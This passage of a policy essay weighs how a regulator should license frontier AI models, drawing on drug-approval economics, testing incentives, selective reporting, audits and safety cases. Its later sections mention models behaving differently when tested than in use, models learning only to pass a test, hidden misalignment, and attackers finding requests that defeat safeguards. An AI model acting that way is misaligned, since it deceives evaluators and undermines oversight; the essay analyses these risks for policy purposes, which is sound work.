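The argument from waiting is stronger on this point. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible step, such as building on a wilderness, should have to meet a higher standard if better information is expected. Waiting lets a government decide later whether to build or to preserve the wilderness, a choice it loses once it builds.

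Suppose a model has a 0.8 per cent chance of being unsafe, and H is again 99 times B. Under the rule, the regulator should approve it because the risk is below 1 per cent. Releasing it now has an expected loss of 0.79 times B, compared with 0.99 times B for never releasing it. Suppose also that the better test from the earlier example will be ready in six months, and that delaying a safe model until then loses 5 per cent of B. If the regulator waits and follows the test result, the expected loss falls to about 0.30 times B. Waiting would remain the better choice until the delay lost about 60 per cent of B.

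So a regulator can have good reason to hold back a model that it expects to be safe. Unlike maximin, this argument also implies a point at which the regulator should stop waiting. The regulator still needs rough probabilities, but they can be less exact than those the simple rule requires, because waiting is clearly better across a wide range of figures in the example.

The argument that a wrong approval is much worse assumes that the regulator can later reverse a refusal, that nobody can fully reverse a release, and that useful information will arrive in the meantime without the delay doing too much harm. The assumption about information is the easiest to challenge. If Altman was right that some evidence of safety comes only from real-world use, people may learn little from a model that sits unreleased for six months. A limited release from the company's own servers would provide some of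 that information and would still be mostly possible to reverse.

The value of waiting is a weaker argument against a small trial than against publishing a model's parameters. Opponents can object that a better test will always be expected soon, so a cautious agency could wait forever. A regulator that relies on the value of waiting should therefore say what information it is waiting for and when it expects to have it.

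### What delay costs

Everything so far depends on B, which includes much more than the company's lost sales that supporters of licensing often count. A wrong refusal can keep a useful product from patients and researchers, and it may lead them to use something worse. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) argues that people who could not yet get a COVID-19 vaccine turned to remedies that did not have to be safe or effective, because the FDA did not control them. He concludes that the faster approvals of 2020 brought huge net benefits to health and to the wider economy. AI users who couldn't get a carefully tested model might likewise turn to an older or foreign model with fewer safeguards.

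Opponents' most serious claim about delay is that it could let a less careful developer take the lead in AI. That would increase B, perhaps greatly. If a wrong refusal were as harmful as a wrong approval, the limit would rise to 50 per cent, and a regulator should approve any model it thought more likely to be safe than unsafe. Competition can also reduce H. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, refusing this one avoids only a month of the danger.

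But that claim holds only if the rival is close behind, less careful and not subject to the same rules, and if the delay is long enough to matter. A company a year ahead would keep its lead through a three-month review. A company refused a public release may still be able to use the model in its own research or share it with people who defend computer networks. Refusing permission to train a model slows the company much more. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a better objection to a training licence than to a release licence, and to long reviews than to short ones.

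The same reasoning can favour caution. If the leading company and its rival are each racing because they fear the other, neither would lose ground under a rule that slowed both. Delay would still postpone the benefits, but B would no longer include the risk of being overtaken.

### Fifty years of argument about drug approval

Economists have tried to measure wrong approvals and wrong refusals in medicine since the early 1970s. The most influential study, Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), examined the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs effective. To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new compounds each year to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Projected forward, this relationship predicted about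 41 new compounds a year after 1962, but only about 16 a year appeared.

That might have been a success if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been leading doctors to buy useless drugs, sales would have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He found little sign of such a drop before or after the law. He concluded that the law had reduced the supply of good and bad drugs alike, as an arbitrary quota would have. By his estimate, consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million by buying fewer ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

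Some of his own evidence is less clear. He checked new drugs against evaluations by the American Medical Association. On a harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20 per cent) were unproven or a poor choice compared with an alternative, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (just under 10 per cent). He did not accept this as proof of improvement, because such a difference had about a 7 per cent chance of arising by luck. He also calculated that wasted spending had stayed at about the same share of the value of new drugs. Still, the law may have screened out bad drugs better than his comparison with a quota suggests.

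The FDA attacked the study at Senate hearings in 1973. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, officials pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and said the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. The first objection was weak, since Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline. Peltzman replied to the second that the agency's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change.

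Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a more damaging criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman had attributed the whole shortfall to the law, but other things changed around the same time. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and advances in science led companies to run more safety tests.

To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where regulators began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Attributing the whole British decline to other causes, they estimated that the American rules had multiplied the average cost of a new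 drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost. So the law had a large effect, though it probably did not cause everything Peltzman blamed on it.

Neither study covers wrong approvals of dangerous drugs in much depth. Peltzman left safety out of the 1973 paper and dealt with it separately. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters like thalidomide the law had prevented. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost from side effects. Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, was one example in this debate. British doctors later found that it could damage patients' eyes, sometimes severely, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The harm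 from a wrong approval can take years to appear, and refusing the drug looks like a mistake until then.

Generic medicines give a cleaner measure of what delay costs, because doctors already know the drug. Mulligan reports that the median approval took 42 months in 2015, despite a legal deadline of 180 days. An FDA study found that a generic cost only 6 per cent less than the branded drug when it was the only generic on sale, and 48 per cent less when there were two. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before May 2017 to 73 a month in the next two. Adjusted for inflation, prescription prices rose by 3.7 per cent in the first period and fell by 1.5 per cent in the second. Other changes in the market may explain part of the fall, but the figures are good evidence that slow approval keeps prices up even when almost nobody doubts the product.

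### One standard does not suit every drug

Another line of research weighs the harm from wrong approvals against the harm from wrong refusals to work out how strict approval should be. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass, and they asked whether that limit minimises the total harm to patients.

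They assumed that a new drug is equally likely to work or to have no benefit and some harmful side effects. They measured harm per patient on a scale where death counts as 1. For a wrong approval, they set the harm at 0.07, based on data on injuries from medical treatment. For a wrong refusal, they used the severity of the disease. This was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which has few effective treatments, and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted the harm to patients who receive a bad drug during the trial, and the harm to everyone else who waits for a good drug while the trial runs. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

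For pancreatic cancer, the best trial would let an ineffective drug pass 27.9 per cent of the time, more than ten times the usual rate. The figure was 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and only 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, so the standard rule was too lenient for prostate cancer. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), the published version under the same title, gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

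Those percentages are the chance that a bad drug passes, not the chance that a drug that has passed is bad. The same harm estimates can go into the formula for the default. For pancreatic cancer, the highest acceptable chance that the drug is bad is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 91 per cent. For prostate cancer it is about 42 per cent. If each drug had a 50 per cent chance of being bad and there were no trial, a regulator should approve the pancreatic cancer drug and refuse the prostate cancer drug, because the better default depends on what happens to patients without the drug.

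The study's figures are less precise than they look. It uses one estimate of side effects for all 25 diseases, and a drug company would often have earlier results that justified a starting point other than 50 per cent. The large difference between diseases is more convincing than any single percentage.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about uniform standards applies well to frontier AI. A model that a company runs on its own servers for vetted hospitals has a smaller H than the same model with its parameters published, and it may have a larger B than another email-writing chatbot. A regulator that demanded the same proof for all three releases would be too strict with some or too lenient with others.

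An AI agency would probably also face political pressure against wrong approvals. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. Hearings into approvals were so common that the agency had not tried to count them. A patient harmed by a drug can testify, but someone who dies because a drug was not approved usually never knows it existed. An AI agency would have the same reason to avoid visible disasters at the expense of invisible benefits. This is a reason to check its estimate of B carefully, but it does not show that the estimate would be low enough to change the default.

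Peltzman's cost estimates apply less well to frontier AI. He acknowledged that his method was "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", and the argument over frontier AI is largely about unusual harms and benefits. Most drugs injure one patient at a time, so officials can add up the injuries and withdraw the product. Taleb and colleagues call such risks thin-tailed, because no single event makes up much of the total. Pandemics and financial crises are fat-tailed, meaning one event can outweigh all the others. If AI risks are fat-tailed too, an estimate of H based on years of moderate losses could be badly misleading.

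In the drug studies, most of the harm also falls on the patients who take the drug, and they might have chosen the risk because they were desperate. A person dying of pancreatic cancer can reasonably accept a 28 per cent error rate. The victims of an engineered epidemic would not have chosen their risk. Their losses belong in H, but the drug studies provide no estimate of how large H is.

An AI regulator could at least be open about how it weighs wrong approvals against wrong refusals. Montazerhodjat and Lo run their own method in reverse and find that the usual trial standard, a 2.5 per cent error rate with a 90 per cent chance of approving an effective drug, would be ideal only for a mild disease that affected about 17,500 people. Outsiders could examine an AI agency's decisions in the same way. If the agency refused a model that it thought had a 0.45 per cent chance of being unsafe, it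 would be treating a wrong approval as more than 220 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and Congress could ask it to defend that figure.

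## Who should produce the evidence?

An agency can quantify a model's risk only if somebody has tested it. In the earlier example, one good test turned a refusal into an approval. Whoever pays for testing usually also decides how many tests to run and when to stop.

The developer is the obvious candidate, because it knows most about the model and can most easily learn more. It has the training records, the unfinished versions of the model and staff who have worked with them for months. It can run another test on its own computers, while an agency would first need access to the model and people who understood it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note that governments have set up AI safety institutes to narrow this gap, but think some of what developers know would be hard to pass on even if the law required it.

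The burden of proof also affects how much a developer wants to know. If the agency had to prove that a model was dangerous, any alarming test result could help the agency's case, so the developer would have a reason not to run tests. Compulsory disclosure doesn't solve this, because a developer can't disclose the result of a test it never ran. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, a missing test counts against it.

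Buhl and colleagues list conditions in which a regulator should ask developers for a safety case instead of writing specific rules. Developers supply evidence under either system. With specific rules, though, the government has to work out which tests and safeguards are good enough, whereas with safety cases the developer does. That is the harder part of the burden, and it makes most sense to give it to developers when:

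- experts can't say with confidence which precautions would make the product safe enough
- rules are slow and difficult to change
- developers have much better information and expertise than the regulator
- the product could do great harm
- the requirement covers only a few developers
- those developers can afford the cost

Buhl and colleagues thought most of these conditions probably held for frontier AI, but they were less sure about the size of the risk, on which experts disagreed. The conditions fit the largest developers much better than a small company that adapts someone else's open-weight model, because the small company may know little more about the model than the regulator does.

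The company that knows most about an AI model also gains most from its approval. Economists have studied this conflict of interest in economic models where a firm produces the evidence and a regulator decides whether to grant approval.

### Testing until the regulator says yes

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a regulator that can veto a product from a firm that knows more about it. The firm can run experiments before it applies, and the regulator sees the results. The 2004 draft allows up to two experiments. A firm with reasons for optimism that the regulator can't see needs one success to meet the regulator's standard, while a firm with weaker reasons needs two.

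Suppose a firm applies after one success. If only firms with stronger products applied at this stage, the regulator would approve them all. But then firms with weaker products would apply too, which could pull the average below the standard. If that happened, the regulator would have to refuse at least some of these applications without knowing which products were weaker.

Firms with the best products tend to apply early, those with middling products test the most, and those with the worst give up. A long record of testing is therefore not a sign of safety in itself, since the developer may have needed several attempts to get a good result. The regulator's veto still helps, because a firm that didn't need permission would skip the experiments and sell its product. Every product in the draft would make some money, even though it starts out below the regulator's standard.

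Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, show that the conflict between firm and regulator remains even if the firm has no private knowledge. In their model, the firm and regulator start with the same estimate of a product's quality and see the same results. But the firm pays for the research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough for approval.

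For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 models are safe, that a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and that testing is free and instant. Under the threshold formula, the regulator should approve any model that is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe. Suppose also that each developer decides when to stop testing and then makes a single request, which the regulator must accept or refuse. The regulator then approves all 900 safe models and about 9 unsafe ones. The harm from the unsafe models cancels out the benefit of the safe ones, so the public is no better off than if the regulator had refused everything.

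A regulator that can ask for more evidence makes better decisions. It has no reason to stop at the break-even point, because the firm pays for the research. If testing were free and instant, the regulator could insist on certainty and would never approve an unsafe model or reject a safe one.

When tests cost money, an agency's veto makes firms test longer after good results but give up sooner after bad ones. A firm that faces a higher standard expects to spend more before it wins approval, so a few poor results are enough to make it abandon a product, and some of the products abandoned this way are good. In an AI licensing system, a developer with a safe model might give up because an early test went badly and the agency seemed likely to demand many more tests.

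Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator can reduce this loss by committing to a standard before testing begins. The best standard is more lenient than the one the regulator would be tempted to demand later, and both sides gain because the firm tests for longer. An AI agency that set its requirements only after seeing a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would lose this advantage.

### When the evidence costs too much

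Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, society does best by leaving the approval decision to the firm. The regulator in their model demands too much evidence because it doesn't pay for the research and ignores the firm's profits. As research becomes more expensive, the loss of good products under the regulator eventually outweighs the harm from the extra wrong approvals when the firm decides. If delay does enough harm, leaving the decision to the firm is better no matter how cheap the research is.

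This result gives opponents of licensing less support than it seems to. The firm in the model must persuade users, or doctors acting for them, before it can release a product. It has to show its results and make one take-it-or-leave-it request, which they can refuse. The argument for leaving the decision to the firm and its customers doesn't carry over to AI, because most victims of an AI disaster might not be customers.

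Months of delay are a stronger objection than the cost of the tests, particularly if the model would have large benefits. The cost is a weak objection for a model that will earn billions.

Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that counts the firm's research costs along with the effects on everyone else. Such a regulator should sometimes set a standard so high that a firm with an unpromising product never starts testing.

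### Keeping bad products from applying

Deterrence is the main purpose of testing in Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. Let c be the cost of a test, b the value of approval to the company, and p the chance that a bad product passes. A company that knows its product is bad expects to gain p × b − c by applying. It will stay away if

p × b < c, or p < c / b.

The regulator doesn't need to know how many bad products there are, because their owners have no reason to submit them.

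*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) points out that a regulator following maximin, the worst-case rule, must refuse everything if developers submit bad products however strict the test is, since any of them might pass by luck. If a strict test deters developers from submitting bad products, the regulator can still follow the rule and safely approve the products that pass.

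For medicines, Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates how high the pass rate for ineffective drugs can be and still deter companies from testing them. The limit is the average cost of final-stage trials, $119.2 million, divided by an estimate of the average profit from an approved drug, $802 million, or 14.9 per cent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, so their limit is 2.7 per cent. Drug trials conventionally allow a pass rate of 2.5 per cent, which is low enough to deter companies in both cases. Products with more profit at stake need stricter tests, unless the tests also cost more.

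Frontier AI could need a very strict test. Suppose a test costs $50 million and approval is worth $5 billion. To deter developers from submitting models they know are unsafe, the test must pass no more than 1 per cent of unsafe models. The better of the two tests in the earlier example passed 20 per cent. At that rate, a developer that knew its model was unsafe would expect to gain $950 million by applying.

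With a test that weak, a developer would find it worthwhile to apply unless applying cost at least $1 billion. Training the model might cost that much, but the developer has usually already spent that money when it discovers a danger, so the cost no longer deters it from applying.

A subsidy for testing would help developers of safe models who might otherwise give up. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) mentions research on this approach. But a subsidy would also make it cheaper for developers of unsafe models to take the test in the hope of passing by chance. If the government paid half the cost of the $50 million test, an unsafe model's chance of passing could be no higher than 0.5 per cent, rather than 1 per cent, if the test were still to deter these developers.

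### Making the reward depend on the evidence

A regulator that can't make its test strict enough can reduce what a company gains by passing. Under an all-or-nothing licence, a company can profit from testing a drug it knows doesn't work. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), such a company stands to make $1 billion if the drug passes, and can expect to gain $40 million by putting it through a conventional trial. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) propose tying the company's reward to the strength of its evidence, so that a weak result earns little.

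Chugg and colleagues extend this to a company that can look at its results as they arrive and stop testing whenever it likes. They score the evidence so that a bad product has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a one in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, no matter how long the company keeps testing.

Suppose an AI testing programme costs $50 million. At a score of 10, the developer gets a limited release worth $250 million, and at 200 it gets a full release worth another $5 billion. If the model is unsafe, the limited release is worth at most $25 million on average and the full release at most another $25 million, so the developer can't expect to make a profit, whenever it stops testing. This is a good argument for releasing a model in stages, as Marcus proposed in 2023, but each stage should depend on the evidence as well as the number of users.

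A regulator has to know how often an unsafe model would produce a given result to calculate such a score or apply Tetenov's formula. The equivalent rate is much easier to work out for a drug trial with random assignment than for a test of whether an AI model would help someone attack a power grid.

Deterrence also works best on companies that know their product is bad. Tetenov's 2014 draft describes a company that thinks its product is 90 per cent likely to be harmful but would earn a lot if the product turned out well. The company can expect a profit of about two-thirds of the cost of the test, even though the product's expected effect on the public is negative. Frontier developers are probably more like this company than like a fraudster, because they may sincerely hope that a model is safe and apply without being sure.

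Tetenov shows that if a regulator expects some good proposals, it should set a more lenient standard than full deterrence requires and accept a few slightly bad ones. Full deterrence suits a nearly unlimited supply of bad proposals. That describes school reform, where anyone can invent a useless proposal, better than frontier AI, where only a few companies can train a model.

A lenient standard is risky for AI, though. In Tetenov's model, worse products are less likely to pass, so the only bad ones that companies submit are slightly bad. But an AI model with a rare but catastrophic flaw might pass as easily as a safe one. Bates and colleagues warn that a lower standard also encourages trials of products that are less likely to work. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that when companies choose the size of their trials, a more lenient threshold can make their products less likely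 to pass.

### Reporting only the good results

A company that runs its own tests may be able to repeat them and report only the best result to the regulator. If an unsafe model has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test and the runs are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in 100 runs.

Tetenov argues that if one attempt is a bad investment, many attempts are too. This is true if each attempt costs as much as the first, as when a drug company has to recruit new patients. But an AI developer may spend most of its $50 million designing a test, then rerun it on slightly different versions of the model for little more than the cost of computing.

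In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude that regulators should correct for the number of hypotheses tested when testing more of them adds little to the cost, but need not when the cost rises in proportion to the number. A common correction is to divide the allowed false-positive rate by the number of tests, so 100 tests with an overall limit of 1 per cent would each have a limit of 0.01 per cent. The regulator can't make this correction without knowing how many tests there were.

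Selective reporting has badly distorted the evidence on medicines. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions published in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials looked positive, compared with about half of all the trials in the FDA's records.

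Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, considers a regulator that expects criticism for whichever mistake it makes and oversees companies that can hide failed trials. Unlike Tetenov's regulator, this one can't screen out every bad product, partly because some companies can test more cheaply or market their products better. Its best choice is often to grant partial approval, such as a limited release, or to delay its decision.

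### Registration, outside testers and audits

One remedy for selective reporting is to make developers register each test, and the result that would count as a pass, before they run it. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, letting the firm keep its results private would not change the outcome if the firm could prove any result it revealed and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. A regulator that knows which tests took place can assume that any missing result was bad, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it.

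Registration may have made a large difference in medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials that a US government institute had funded to test treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Better standard care may explain some of the fall, since it leaves less room for a new treatment to improve results.

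Companies often ignore registers when nobody enforces the rules, as Guha and colleagues found with clinical trials. An AI regulator that could refuse licences could reject any application that left out a registered test, which would be a simpler sanction than a fine.

A developer could still try a test informally, adjust the model until it passes, and only then register the test. This is good engineering if the adjustment removes the danger, but the model may have learned only to pass that particular test.

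Outside testers can reduce this problem by using tests the developer has never seen. They also need to be independent of the developer, as an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, showed. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

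An AI agency could charge the developer for testing and choose the tester itself. The developer would still be denied a license if the evidence fell short, but it would have less control over the results. Outside testers would need the developer's help, because people who don't know a model well may fail to bring out its most dangerous abilities.

Random audits are a cheaper way to check the tests a developer runs itself. Suppose a developer reports 200 results and 10 are false. If inspectors repeat 20 tests at random, they have about a two in three chance of picking at least one false result. If only one result is false, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If that result is worth $5 billion to the developer, the penalty would have to exceed $45 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Inspectors should always repeat the few tests that decide whether a model gets a licence, and use random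 checks for the rest.

Some evidence will not exist until people use the model. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that reveal new information only once they are under way, when stopping them is costly. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2021) analyses how to combine testing before approval with withdrawal and liability afterwards. An AI licence could follow the same approach by expiring after a fixed period unless the developer submitted new results. This would give the developer a reason to keep looking for dangers after release.

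## Can a developer show that a model is safe?

Registering tests and choosing independent testers help only if the tests can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Licensing would let dangerous models through if almost every model passed, and would keep safe ones out if none could pass. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make the FDA's system work for medicines, and doubted that frontier AI met them yet. At the end of 2026 some of those conditions look closer to being met, but the most important one still holds only for certain kinds of danger.

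### How AI compares with medicines

The FDA approves a particular molecule, which stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about one product. But an AI model's developer can train it further, and other companies can connect it to software that lets it use new tools or work on a task for longer. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter how dangerous a model is. A regulator may then not know whether a changed model is a new product, or whether an accident involving one version is evidence about the others.

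A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by approving a model only in combination with its safeguards and permitted users, as with the deployment card in *Certified Safe*. But evidence about a more narrowly defined combination goes out of date sooner. This approach also works badly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the approved safeguards.

The companies are easier to identify than the products, because only a handful can afford to train a frontier model. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

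A regulator would know which developers to contact but would lack the monitoring systems and staff that officials use to oversee banks. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators track hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Oversight is also harder when companies build on someone else's model, because they can change its risks without having the expertise or access to test it properly. Finding developers that hide their models altogether is a job for enforcement officials.

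Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Drug regulators often accept indirect measures. For example, a company with a cancer drug may show that tumours shrink instead of waiting to count deaths, and doctors can check later whether the patients whose tumours shrank lived longer.

Every test for a catastrophic danger is indirect, because nobody will let a model try to start an epidemic. There are also no past AI catastrophes to check test scores against, so an evaluator may know that a model answers 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly but not whether that makes an epidemic twice as likely or no more likely at all.

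Officials also need to see the tests. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, doctors and patients, but companies still neglect some trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

An AI developer can run a test on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. In 2026 outsiders saw some of this work, but on terms the companies set. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Congress could solve this problem by giving a regulator the right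 to see everything and a duty to keep trade secrets confidential. Even with full access, though, the regulator couldn't measure some risks, because nobody yet knows how to measure them.

### A safety case from top to bottom

Proposals usually ask developers to organise the evidence in a safety case, which Marcus called for in 2023. Regulators of nuclear power, railways and offshore oil and gas already require one before granting some licences. Buhl and colleagues trace the method to a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics complained afterwards that companies had followed design rules without working out whether the whole system was safe.

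In a safety case, the developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supports the argument with evidence, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must show that the system itself is safe, whereas the Blumenthal-Hawley framework required developers only to show that they ran the right safety programmes.

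Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from the certification example, wants to show that it can't give serious help to someone trying to make a particular biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. The top claim is that offering Alder from the company's servers for the next year will not make the weapon noticeably easier to produce. Four smaller claims support it:

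1. People without specialist training get stuck at two difficult steps. The evidence is interviews with weapons experts and records of past attempts.
2. Alder doesn't get them past either step. In a trial, 60 volunteers use Alder to attempt harmless versions of the two steps, and all of them fail.
3. The trial brought out the best that Alder can do. The volunteers had training, good tools and a version of the model that never refuses a request.
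4. Alder won't become much better at this within a year. It still fails after extra training and with better software than the public has.

The last claim is there because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. In the example Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in such software and for substantial extra training. It must write a new safety case once these have used up that margin.

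A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. There may be a way to make the weapon that avoids both steps. The volunteers were beginners, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model. Sixty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 5 per cent. Even if the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all of them are true is only about 81 per cent.

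Critics argue that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. For AI, the main advantage of safety cases is a modest one. They let people who disagree about a model find out which step of the argument they disagree about.

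Some developers may no longer be able to make an argument like Alder's. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of whether its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply.

Once a model can give dangerous help, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep that help from the wrong people. Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest assessment of its own models, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Discovering the gap led Anthropic to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A regulator that had approved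 a model because of those classifiers could have been relying on a false claim for most of a year.

### Showing that a model's aims are safe

A developer may instead accept that its model could do great harm but argue that it would not. This argument is much harder to support with tests. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

If testers give a model every chance to show an ability and it still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that a model's aims are safe, because a model with a rare fault would also behave well in most tests. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. And a claim that a model's aims are safe has to cover situations that testers can't safely create, such as one in which the model really could take control of important computers.

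Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the difference. It makes eight main claims to argue that the risk from misalignment was low, and several of them depend on further claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them.

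Anthropic rated some of the supporting claims no stronger than "somewhat unlikely". If a model did have such a fault, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These are reasonable judgments by people who know the models well, but a regulator could not check most of them by repeating an experiment.

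### What a clean test record proves

For claims that testers can check, simple arithmetic limits how much a clean record proves. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

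(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation works well when n is more than about 30. The last column of the table shows what each bound would allow if people made a billion similar requests a day.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
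| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

A single failure in three million trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. To get back to one in a million, the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures.

Direct testing can't show that a model meets some of the standards suggested for catastrophic risk. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. To show that the risk is below that threshold by counting such events, a developer would need 30 million years of use without one.

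Engineers get around this problem by dividing a large claim into parts that they can test. Suppose a disaster can happen only if two safeguards fail at once. If each fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together no more than about once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each safeguard without a failure would roughly support that figure, so the developer needs about 6,000 trials instead of three million. But the calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If the same cleverly worded request gets past both, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

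Developers can afford to run many AI tests millions of times. The bigger problem is that the bound on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those tested. If a developer produces three million requests by rewording 1,000 originals, it may have little more than 1,000 independent trials, and the bound would be closer to 0.3 per cent.

A low average failure rate is good evidence against accidents but much weaker evidence against deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in ten million defeats a model's safeguards. Three million random tests would have a 74 per cent chance of finding no such request. An attacker who found one could use it repeatedly and share it with others.

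### What the tests of 2026 found

It takes far fewer trials to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it doesn't. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest hacking test. Its designers had made it more secure than an earlier network and had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models found ways to attack it without human help.

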